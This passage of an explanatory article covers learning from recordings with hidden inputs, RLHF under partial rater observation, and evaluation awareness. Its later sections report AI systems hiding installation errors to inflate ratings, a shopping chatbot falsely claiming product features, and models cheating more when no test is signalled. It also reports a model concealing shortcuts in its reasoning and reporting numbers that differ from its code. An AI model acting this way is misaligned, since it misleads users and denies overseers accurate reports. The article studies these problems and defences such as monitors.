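| Recorded: ordinary road, late | 50% of days | 50% of days |
| On time if the learner always takes the toll road | 100% | 50% |
| On time if he never takes it | 0% | 50% |

The recordings contain plenty of days on each road, but the learner still can't tell whether the toll road helps. If he tosses his own coin to choose a road, he takes each road as often as she did. But in the second environment he is late on half of the days when he pays the toll, while she was never late when she paid it.

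Whether this ignorance hurts him depends on the payoffs. If he cares only about punctuality, he should always take the toll road, since it is never the worse choice. But suppose arriving on time is worth 1 and the toll costs 1/2. The toll road is then better by 1/2 in the first environment and worse by 1/2 in the second. Whatever he does, his losses in the two environments add up to 1/2, so by the two-point bound he must lose at least 1/4 in one of them. To find out which environment he is in, he can take the toll road on days he picks without knowing the traffic and see whether he is ever late.

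### Actions that nobody tried

In a simpler example from the same paper, the driver always takes one road and gets a payoff of 1/2. The other road would pay 1 in one environment and 0 in another. A learner who tosses a coin to choose a road limits his worst-case regret to 1/4, which is the best he can do without testing the second road first. A learner who copies the driver risks a regret of 1/2, although he never does worse than she does. Untried actions are therefore mainly a problem for a learner who hopes to beat the agent, or who makes a mistake and ends up somewhere she never went.

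The data have to cover combinations of states and actions, so checking that the agent visited every state isn't enough. In Murjani and Patel's maze, the agent who always waits reaches every state that matters but never runs.

Murjani and Patel's algorithm for comparing two models checks for this. It runs both models on the same history and tracks the pair of states they are in. The data can separate the models only if the agent has some chance of reaching a pair of states and taking an action there for which the models' predictions differ. For all 3,700 pairs of models they tried, the algorithm gave the same answer as checking every history up to a fixed length.

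Untried actions also make it harder to learn from failure. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and earns less than it could have, because of bad planning, a wrong model, or both. They construct a family of environments that produce identical records but differ in how much of the loss comes from each cause. If the loss is 10 points, bad planning could account for any part of it from 0 to 10, so no estimate from the records can guarantee an average error below 5. The model's errors can even be limited to actions the agent never tried.

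The proposed remedy is to adopt a planned change only when its predicted advantage is larger than the world model's possible error, and to collect more evidence otherwise. The tests used three benchmarks where a language model must use software tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the average success rate was 63% without a world model, 51% when the agent always followed one, and 92% with this rule.

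### When a copy is good enough

A hidden input doesn't always spoil a copy. Zhang and colleagues found the exact condition for a single decision, assuming that the learner knows the causal diagram. This is a drawing with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. He doesn't need to know how strong the effects are, and he never has to see the reward. The test has three steps:

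1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the agent's action.
2. Find every remaining route between the action and the reward, ignoring which way the arrows point.
3. Look for a set of variables that the learner can see and that blocks all of these routes.

A variable on a route usually blocks it if the learner takes the variable into account. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the route unless the learner takes it into account.

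If the learner finds such a set, he can copy how often the agent takes each action given those variables, and his rewards will have the same distribution as hers. If no such set exists, no method of copying works in every environment that fits the diagram.

| | Graph that fails | Graph that passes |
|---|---|---|
| What the tail light affects | The driver's action and the reward | Only the driver's action |
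| Routes left after step 1 | action ← tail light → reward, and routes through Z | Only routes through Z |
| Can the learner block them? | No, because he can't see the light | Yes, with Z |

In the graph that passes, the driver reacts to the light, but the light doesn't affect how well her action turns out. The learner can therefore perform as well as she does by replacing her reactions with random variation of the same frequency.

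The test can also show that a learner should ignore something he sees. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the drone also records whether a car on the left brakes. The tail light affects that car and the driver, but not the reward. The weather, which the drone doesn't record, affects the left car and the reward. The arrows from the light and the weather meet at the left car, so using that car's braking as an input opens a route between the driver's action and the reward.

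Suppose the tail light is on half the time and the road is, independently, wet half the time. The first driver slows down whenever the light is on, so she slows down half the time on both wet and dry roads. The car on the left brakes when the light is on, but only if the road is dry, because its driver is afraid of skidding. A learner who uses the left car finds that the first driver always slows down when it brakes, and a third of the time when it doesn't. If he copies this, he slows down two thirds of the time on dry roads but only a third of the time on wet ones, where slowing down probably matters more. If he ignores the left car, he slows down half the time on both, as she does.

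In an experiment based on real motorway recordings, Zhang and colleagues compared the distribution of each copy's rewards with the driver's. On a scale from 0 to 2, the total difference was 0.002 for the copy that ignored the left car and 0.29 for the copy that used it.

A learner can sometimes imitate the driver even when the test fails, because the test uses only the diagram, and the recorded frequencies may help. Suppose the action affects the reward only through the distance to the car in front, and the drone records that distance. The learner can then try to match how often the driver kept a safe distance. If always braking would keep the distance safe 90% of the time, never braking would keep it safe 50% of the time, and the driver kept it safe 82% of the time, the learner should brake with probability 0.8.

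To do this, he has to know what each action would do to the distance, and the recordings may mislead him about that. In some diagrams he can still work it out. Suppose the action x affects the distance s only through a recorded variable w, such as the car's deceleration, and the hidden input doesn't affect w directly. He can measure how x changes w, then how w changes s among occasions with the same action, and combine the two:

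P(s | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(s | w, x′) P(x′),

where do(x) means that somebody sets the action to x from outside.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to several actions in a row, working backwards from the last one. Long sequences are harder to copy because a learner who can't see the hidden input may be unable to correct an earlier mistake (*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

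Applying the test to a robot that acts a thousand times would take too long. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies it to a short window of recent steps, which is valid if no effect lasts longer than the window. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that nobody records. The expert sees which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. A learner who uses the compass may find that the expert turns right when the compass points east, because a gust caused both the turn and the reading. Once the wind changes, that learner steers the robot into walls.

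Tagor and colleagues' methods leave out the compass. They reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal diagram almost never reached the goal. Because the direction the robot faces stays hidden, this task doesn't strictly pass the test, and the theory doesn't guarantee the good results.

### Working out the hidden input along the way

If the hidden input persists for a while, the learner may be able to infer it from the results of his actions. A slight skid at the first bend, for example, is evidence of ice. He can use such evidence by basing each action on the whole history of the drive instead of the current moment. But the history also contains his own actions, and he may misread them. In the recordings, fast driving is a sign that there is no ice, because the drivers had heard the forecast. A learner who applies this to himself will conclude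 from his own speed that the road is safe.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner who studies recordings of her choices correctly infers that whichever box she opens contains the prize. He then has to choose without knowing where it is, so he picks a box at random. If he treats this choice like one of hers, he will be certain that his box contains the prize, when the probability is only 1/2. He should treat his choice as an intervention, which is no evidence of where the prize is, and update his beliefs only on what he finds in the box.

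Vuorio and colleagues use a version with five slot machines. One is special and pays on 3/4 of pulls, and the others pay on 1/4. The expert knows which one is special. She pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner sees many of her games, in which the special machine varies, and then plays a new game himself.

Suppose the learner's first pull, chosen at random, pays nothing. A failure is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the special one, so the odds that this machine is special, compared with any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. The expert is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is special, so if the learner treats his own pull as if the expert had made it, he also multiplies the odds by six, and they double instead. After ten pulls of the same machine, two of which paid, the odds should be 729 to 1 against it being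 special, but a learner who counts every pull this way puts them at about 83,000 to 1 in favour.

Write c for the hidden input, a for each past action and o for what followed it. The two ways of updating are

- mistaken: P(c) × the product of P(a | c) P(o | a, c) over all past steps
- correct: P(c) × the product of P(o | a, c) over all past steps.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) compared learners who used these two formulas in a similar game with five machines. After each pull, the learner got feedback, sometimes wrong, on whether he had chosen the right machine. Swamy and colleagues varied how often the feedback was wrong and how often the expert made mistakes, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls each.

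The learner who used the correct formula matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so contained no information. The learner who used the mistaken formula also matched her in some settings. In others he chose a machine at random and stayed with it for all 2,000 pulls, and it was the right machine in only one game in five. A small change in either error rate could make the difference between success and failure.

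The change is abrupt because two kinds of evidence compete at every pull. With an expert who is right 60% of the time, the change should happen when the feedback is wrong about 14% of the time. If the feedback is more accurate than that, on average it outweighs the false evidence from the learner's own choices, and he eventually leaves a bad machine. If it is less accurate, the false evidence outweighs the feedback, and his confidence in the bad machine grows with every pull. An expert who makes more mistakes misleads the learner less, because her choices are weaker evidence about which machine is special.

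### Why practice helps

Most learners fit a model that predicts the expert's next action from the history so far, without writing down either formula. In her recordings, her previous action often predicts her next one well, so the model learns to repeat the previous action. Engineers have seen self-driving systems do this with steering, braking and acceleration.

Practice changes the data the model learns from. In DAgger, the learner acts in the environment, and the expert says what she would have done at each point. The histories now contain the learner's own random first moves, which don't predict the expert's answers, so the model learns to rely on the feedback instead. The learner can also practise without the expert's help by comparing whole runs of his own with hers, as some forms of reward inference do.

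Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner who practises can eventually match the expert's average reward if the history ultimately reveals the hidden input and early mistakes can be corrected. A learner who uses only recordings has no such guarantee. In some environments, his early mistakes keep lowering his reward for the rest of the run, even if he learns to predict the expert's actions in her own runs perfectly.

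The same pattern appeared with a simulated running robot that had to keep to a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner saw only whether the robot was above or below it. Adding the last five steps of history made a learner trained only on recordings perform worse on average. A learner that practised with DAgger had no such drop, and with enough time the history improved its predictions of the expert's actions.

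An expert may not be available to answer questions, so Vuorio and colleagues let the learner explore alone. He learns how the hidden input affects what happens, uses this to infer its likely value in each of the expert's recordings, and then learns what the expert does for each value. The method requires the hidden input to stay constant throughout a run. In theory, the learner could skip exploring if he had infinitely many recordings of infinite length in which the expert repeatedly tries every action in every state.

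These methods don't help with a tail light that changes from moment to moment and leaves no trace in anything the learner sees.

### Noise that the driver doesn't see either

So far the driver has known the hidden input, but sometimes nobody does. When a drone turns during a demonstration, the pilot may be avoiding a no-fly zone on her map, or the wind may have pushed it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2026) combines both possibilities in one framework. The learner should try to infer where the no-fly zone is without copying the effects of the wind, which the pilot never intended. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls hidden inputs that the expert knows privileged information, and those she doesn't know confounding noise.

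Shao and colleagues' main example is the price of airline tickets. Experts set a profit margin based on the season and coming events, which the records leave out. Fuel and other operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, then raise or lower the actual price. High costs can last for weeks, so the same costs that raised last week's price and reduced sales can also raise this week's price. A learner who looks only at the records may conclude that the experts respond to poor sales by charging more.

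To avoid this mistake, Shao and colleagues use older records. They assume that the noise at one time is independent of the noise k steps earlier, and that it adds to the action the expert intended, with an average of zero. If aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ the history up to now and π the policy the learner wants, then π must satisfy

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The policy's errors must average zero whatever the older history was. Suppose we use the old records to select weeks in which sales average 10 seats more than usual, and prices in those weeks average $20 more. Today's fuel costs are unrelated to records that old, so they can't explain the $20. If the experts were responding only to sales, they must charge $2 more for each extra seat. The old records serve as what economists call an instrument. The history also contains clues about the season, so the learner can partly infer what only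 the experts knew.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket sales and three simulated robots, with 20,000 recorded expert steps in each. It earned more than the alternatives in all four. In the ticket simulation, ordinary cloning, with or without the history, did little better than acting at random. A method that removed the noise but ignored the experts' private knowledge did better than cloning but worse than the new method. With k = 20, the new method lost most of its advantage over the noise-removing method, because records from 20 steps ago revealed very little about the current season.

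They also prove a limit on how much less than the expert the learner earns over T steps:

loss ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error in fitting the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how much the noise disturbs the run. The last term, δ, is the largest total variation distance between the expert's private information and what the history reveals about it. More recordings reduce ε but not δ. The factor T² is typical of learners who work from recordings alone. This learner doesn't practise either, so he could still mistake his own early actions for the expert's.

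The method also needs a value for k, which the learner generally can't confirm from the data. Setting k too low leaves the old records correlated with today's fuel costs, while setting it too high makes them poor predictors of today's sales. Shao and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for drones and ticket prices, but not for much of healthcare, where hidden factors often do more than add noise to a decision.

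## Human raters who see only part of what an AI did

Unlike the drivers and pilots, who saw more than the learner that copied them, people who rate an AI system's work often have less information than the computer they are helping to train, which may hold a full record of what the system did.

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly by having people compare two pieces of a system's work and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the system so that its work scores higher on that model. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The rater is the agent here, and the training process is the learner. The hidden input is whatever the system did that the rater couldn't see, so it can't affect her ratings.

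In an early example from 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the raters watched videos and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. The hand therefore got good ratings for the wrong behaviour.

### What a rating measures

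Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such ratings can reveal. In their model, the system passes through a sequence of states, each with a reward, and the rewards add up to the sequence's return. The rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. She then gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced the log, and values the log at

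V(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s),

where B(s|o) is her probability for sequence s after seeing log o, and G(s) is the return of s. When she compares two logs, she chooses by the same noisy rule as the cat, so she usually picks the one she values more. Real people don't calculate like this, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. It earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The assistant can switch off error messages, and hiding a failure this way loses it 1 more point. Suppose a rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

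| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA worked | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The first two rows have the same log, so they get the same rating. Hiding an error makes a failure look 2 points better but actually makes it 1 point worse.

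### Looking better and proving too much

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, training favours whatever the rater values most on average, which may not have the highest average return. The next table compares the assistant's three main options in two cases. In case 1, half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed and the rater is undecided, as before. In case 2, only one attempt in ten succeeds, and she is 90% sure that a log showing only the drivers conceals a failure.

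| Plan after the drivers | Case 1: true | Case 1: to the rater | Case 2: true | Case 2: to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the assistant should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but training teaches it to hide them. With these rewards, hiding errors stops being worthwhile only when the rater is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. In case 2, she is that suspicious. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but training teaches it to try CUDA anyway, even though the attempt will probably fail, because stopping would look to her like a cover-up.

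Lang and colleagues call the first distortion deceptive inflation, a name that refers to the effect on the rater and doesn't require an intention to deceive. They call the second overjustification. Their human example is a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with her adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The adviser is better informed, but the hour would have been better spent on something else.

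They also prove that if ordinary RLHF picks a suboptimal plan, at least one of these distortions must be present. A plan's average value to the rater equals its true average return, plus her average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. RLHF can pick a worse plan only if the overestimate minus the underestimate is larger for that plan than for the best one, so the rater must overestimate the worse plan more, underestimate it less, or both.

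Sometimes training fails to teach the best behavior no matter how much the rater trusts what she can't see. In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so a success looks the same as not trying. The assistant can choose a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading it. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, using the detailed log loses 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The best plan is to try NumPy with the default log. But if the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, training teaches the assistant to skip NumPy and get credit for it anyway. If she thinks the chance is lower, training teaches the assistant to use the detailed log. Training never favors the best plan, because that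 plan produces the same log as skipping NumPy when the installation works and an error message when it doesn't.

The problem arises partly because the rater's beliefs stay the same while the system's behaviour changes. Once the assistant always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden, a log that shows only the drivers always means that the CUDA installation failed. Lang and colleagues prove that a rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would value each plan correctly on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

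A rater also can't always solve the problem by rating strategically. Suppose careful work is better than sloppy work but looks the same to her, except that careful work visibly fails one time in a hundred and sloppy work never does. If she rates work without a visible failure higher than work with one, training favours sloppy work. If she rates it lower, training favours failing on purpose.

These examples are deliberately small, but there is some evidence of the same effect in people. Lang and Forré cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people had limited time or skill to check answers and programs from trained language models, and the models misled them into overrating the work.

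### What the ratings can't detect

The training process may be unable to infer what the rater wants, even if it has unlimited ratings and is corrected for her partial view with an exact description of what she sees and believes.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off. Suppose the rater considers both settings equally likely when she sees that log. Her beliefs about three of the possible sequences then form a small matrix, with a row for each log and a column for each sequence.

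| | Worked, errors on | Worked, errors off | Failed, errors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows success | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Log shows an error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Her value for a log is the sum of each number in its row times the return of that sequence. If the return in the first column falls by 100 and the return in the second rises by 100, the changes cancel in the first row and don't affect the second. A rater who strongly preferred her software installed with errors off would therefore give the same ratings as one who didn't care. A system trained on the changed returns would always switch errors off.

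Mathematicians call the set of changes that a matrix turns into zeros its kernel. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits the ratings produced by the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must lie in the kernel of the belief matrix, so that it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log. It must also be possible to produce G′ by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along each sequence. The change of 100 meets the second condition because success with errors on and success with errors off are separate states, each with its own reward.

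Potential shaping normally affects only the constant c, so it does no harm here unless the environment changes, as it did when the cat's door was locked. The ambiguity in G′ is more serious because it can change which plan is best. The 100 could have been any other number, so there is no general limit on how bad the result of a wrong guess might be.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

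In the NumPy example, the second condition removes the ambiguity. Suppose Python is worth 1 point and the rater thinks silence about NumPy is equally likely to mean success or no attempt. Counting from an empty log, she values the logs as follows:

- An attempt at NumPy without Python, which always fails, is worth −1.
- Python followed by a failed attempt at NumPy is worth 0.
- Python followed by silence is worth 3.5.

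The first value shows that a failure is worth −1. A failure is worth the same after Python, so the second value shows that Python alone is worth 1. The third value is the average of Python alone and Python with NumPy, so Python and NumPy together must be worth 6, which makes NumPy worth 5. Her ratings for the clear logs make it possible to interpret the ambiguous log.

This works only if the learner is right about what she believes. If it assumes she gives success a probability of 25% instead of 50%, the same ratings imply that NumPy is worth 10. If it assumes 45%, they imply 5.6, which is much closer. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when correct beliefs would determine the returns, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred returns. How small depends on the belief matrix. If the rater gave success a probability of only 2% and the learner assumed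 1%, it would again infer that NumPy is worth 10.

Lang and colleagues used simulated raters to compare ordinary RLHF with training that takes the rater's beliefs into account, on two versions of each installation example. Ordinary RLHF produced a plan that wasn't the best in all four tests, while the other training produced the best plan in three. It failed in case 1 of the CUDA example, where the ratings leave the returns ambiguous. The returns are also ambiguous in case 2, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

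### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. They do this because people reading a log of thousands of lines don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it. Her rating is the sum of how much she likes each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present.

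In one example, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. Her ratings therefore contain no information about her view of security flaws, and even a reward function that gives points for flaws fits them perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a flaw solves the problem. Say she gives 2 points to valid code with no other relevant feature, and −3 to similar code with a flaw she notices. A flaw must then be worth −5 to her, and the learner can lower the score of the code whose flaw she missed.

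According to Lang and Forré, the rater can miss some mistakes as long as her beliefs about the examples, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. This means she must sometimes notice each kind of problem. The learner also has to know which features are really present and which ones the rater believes are present.

They suggest using one large AI model to look for the features that are really there and a second to imitate the rater's understanding, for example by being told to think like a typical human evaluator. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they call imitating the rater the most speculative part. A model told to think like a person might write what that person would write while still internally representing a flaw the person would miss.

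### Showing the rater more

Another approach is to change what the rater sees. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot can see each product's features, so a customer who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can improve its ratings by making her too optimistic. Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens after the purchase and show her the result before she rates the advice.

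A language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0, a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their average benefit fell below zero, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. When customers saw simulated outcomes before rating the chatbot, both rose. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two of them did, while the other chatbot told her the truth. A study with human participants also favoured the new method.

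The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by misleading her about the outcome. But the simulation helps only with facts that show up in the outcome, so a security flaw that nobody exploits there would stay hidden.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that handwritten belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks. It leaves the original rating unchanged and adds a monitor, a second AI model that reads the complete record of what the system did and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. If a claim holds up, the monitor gains points and the system loses some. The monitor loses points for false accusations and missed deception.

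They prove that with a perfect verifier, the system does best by not deceiving anyone if the average penalty for a deceptive plan is larger than the extra overestimate the plan gains from the rater. In case 1 of the CUDA example, hiding errors gains 1.5 points of overestimate and half of all attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 3 points for each hidden failure is large enough. A similar guarantee holds with an imperfect verifier, as long as its errors are small enough that a correct claim still scores better than an incorrect one.

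Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also beat the best alternatives by 15.3% in web search and 39.8% in online shopping, measured on tasks completed without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the system it monitored.

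## An AI model that behaves well under test

Human raters may miss part of what an AI system did. People who test a finished model can often see everything it did, but they want to know what it will do in other environments.

Suppose a company worries that its programming assistant might cheat, for example by writing code that only prints the answers the checks expect. The company gives the assistant 10,000 tasks and finds no cheating. The assistant may be following the rule "never cheat" or the rule "never cheat on a task that looks like a test", since either could produce this result.

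In many of the earlier cases, the learner lacked some fact about the agent's environment, such as the tunnel's crossing time. This evaluator built the assistant's environment and knows all about it, but he doesn't know the rest of the assistant's policy, meaning what it does on inputs that no test contains. The billions of numbers that make up the model, stored on the company's computers, determine what it does on those inputs, but as with the goal in Kosoy's encryption game, nobody can simply read the answer off. The evaluator can run the model on any input he thinks of, but not on every possible input.

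The argument about the two towns still applies when the two possibilities are rules inside an agent, because it requires only that both give the data the same probability. The table shows how an evaluator's beliefs might change.

| Rule the assistant follows | Before the tests | After it passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 90% | 98.9% |
| Cheats often, in tests and elsewhere | 9% | practically 0 |
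| Cheats only when nothing suggests a test | 1% | 1.1% |

The tests were worth running because they ruled out the assistant that cheats openly. But they did not change the odds between the first rule and the last, which remain 90 to 1, and neither would another million tasks of the same kind.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

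1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only on a finite set of histories, where a history is everything that has passed between them so far.
2. The candidate rules may depend on a signal that the model can observe and that is correlated with being in a test, such as the wording of its instructions.
3. At least two candidates act identically on every history in the tests, given any signal that can occur there, and differently on some history outside them.

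Therefore, no test confined to those histories can show which rule the model follows. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses, averaged over the possible signals. The evaluator's messages don't depend on which rule is true, and by the third assumption the responses have the same probabilities under both rules. So the two rules give the same probability to every history and to every score calculated from it.

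The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, and it does not establish how likely such pairs of rules are. For example, if the evaluator knew that the model was too simple to react to its context, tests might be enough to identify its rule.

The proof doesn't need the second assumption, which is included to make the third believable and to explain why random sampling, the usual remedy for finite tests, may fail. Suppose the company draws its 10,000 tasks at random from those that users set, and the assistant behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it never cheats on them, the company can be 95% confident that it cheats on fewer than about 3 real tasks in 10,000. So the finite number of tests is not a great obstacle, at least for behaviour that isn't extremely rare.

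If a signal distinguishes tests from real use, the tests are no longer a random sample of the assistant's behaviour. The assistant can write an honest program for a task in a test and a dishonest one for the same task when a user sets it, so even testing every task that users will ever set wouldn't be enough to show how it behaves in use.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path if it sees enough guardrails and a shortcut if it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were there only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

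Ten runs without guardrails would almost certainly separate these agents, since the agent that takes shortcuts has only about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten without taking one. But the evaluator has to think of removing the guardrails, because even another 100,000 runs with them would not have revealed the difference.

The theorem applies whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. It covers both a model that has come to depend on the format of its tests and one that pursues a different goal when it sees no sign of a test. These two models look the same to the evaluator.

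### Do models recognise tests?

BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an unusually clear case in which, in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises examples from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the report its developer published about the model and its tests). Researchers used a tool that puts the model's internal activity into words. In one test about sponsored content, the tool's output referred to an evaluation of advertising integrity, but the model's answer gave no hint of this.

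Anthropic measured this more systematically for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the idea of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

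If the readouts are right, the theorem's second assumption holds for this model in a large share of audits. That doesn't mean the model would have behaved badly otherwise. As cheema objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A choice counted in the 43% could be as harmless as telling the user that a scenario looks artificial.

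### Does their behaviour change?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure the effect directly. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the instructions included an extra line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 34% and the 43% describe one model.

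The drop from 34% to 7% is large, but peralice calls the results tentative. They come from a few days' work on one task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that this line would make a difference. The line may also have worked as a hint to be honest. That hardly matters for the theorem, since a sentence associated with tests changed what the model did in either case, but it matters more for predicting the rate in ordinary use. The 34% also comes from an artificial task, and the rate for real programmers could be higher or lower.

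In *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models sometimes acted more safely when they recognised a test and sometimes less safely. In one case they acted less safely after concluding that the test measured their skill at deception and that they ought to pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage, so the way an evaluator describes the situation may cause some of the sabotage seen in a test.

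Evaluators can try to exclude the runs in which a model mentions a test. Researchers at Anthropic chose their main case studies this way, but said it was far from enough to rule out subtler ways of recognizing a test.

### A written record that became less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating that the answer alone wouldn't reveal. Training can make this evidence less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

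Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not used in any released model. Solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

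If those features track actual cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the cases it mentioned would have seen a fall from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have seen an even larger apparent improvement.

The penalty was meant to make the model cheat less, but the model could also avoid part of it by writing less about cheating. The 61% fall would have appeared whether the model had become more honest or was only writing less about cheating. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

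Written explanations can also mislead without such an accident. Fable 5.2 once reported different numbers from the ones in its code. When peralice's grading program flagged the model for cheating, the model's account of its work seemed so honest that peralice first suspected a fault in the program.

### What the training makes likely

The more likely the rule "cheats only when nothing suggests a test" was before the tests, the more an evaluator should worry about it. Many absurd rules, such as cheating only on Tuesdays, also fit the test results, but nobody worries about them because nothing in a model's training would produce them. The rule about tests may be nearly as unlikely.

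Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on this kind of argument. It states that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or behaviour the developer didn't intend) that nobody has discovered. Its reasons include experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained the current ones. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* also cites the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose. The August report separately discusses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and considers the expected harm from it low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

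Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave well only when told it was being tested. This shows that a model can learn such a rule, but not that ordinary training would teach it one.

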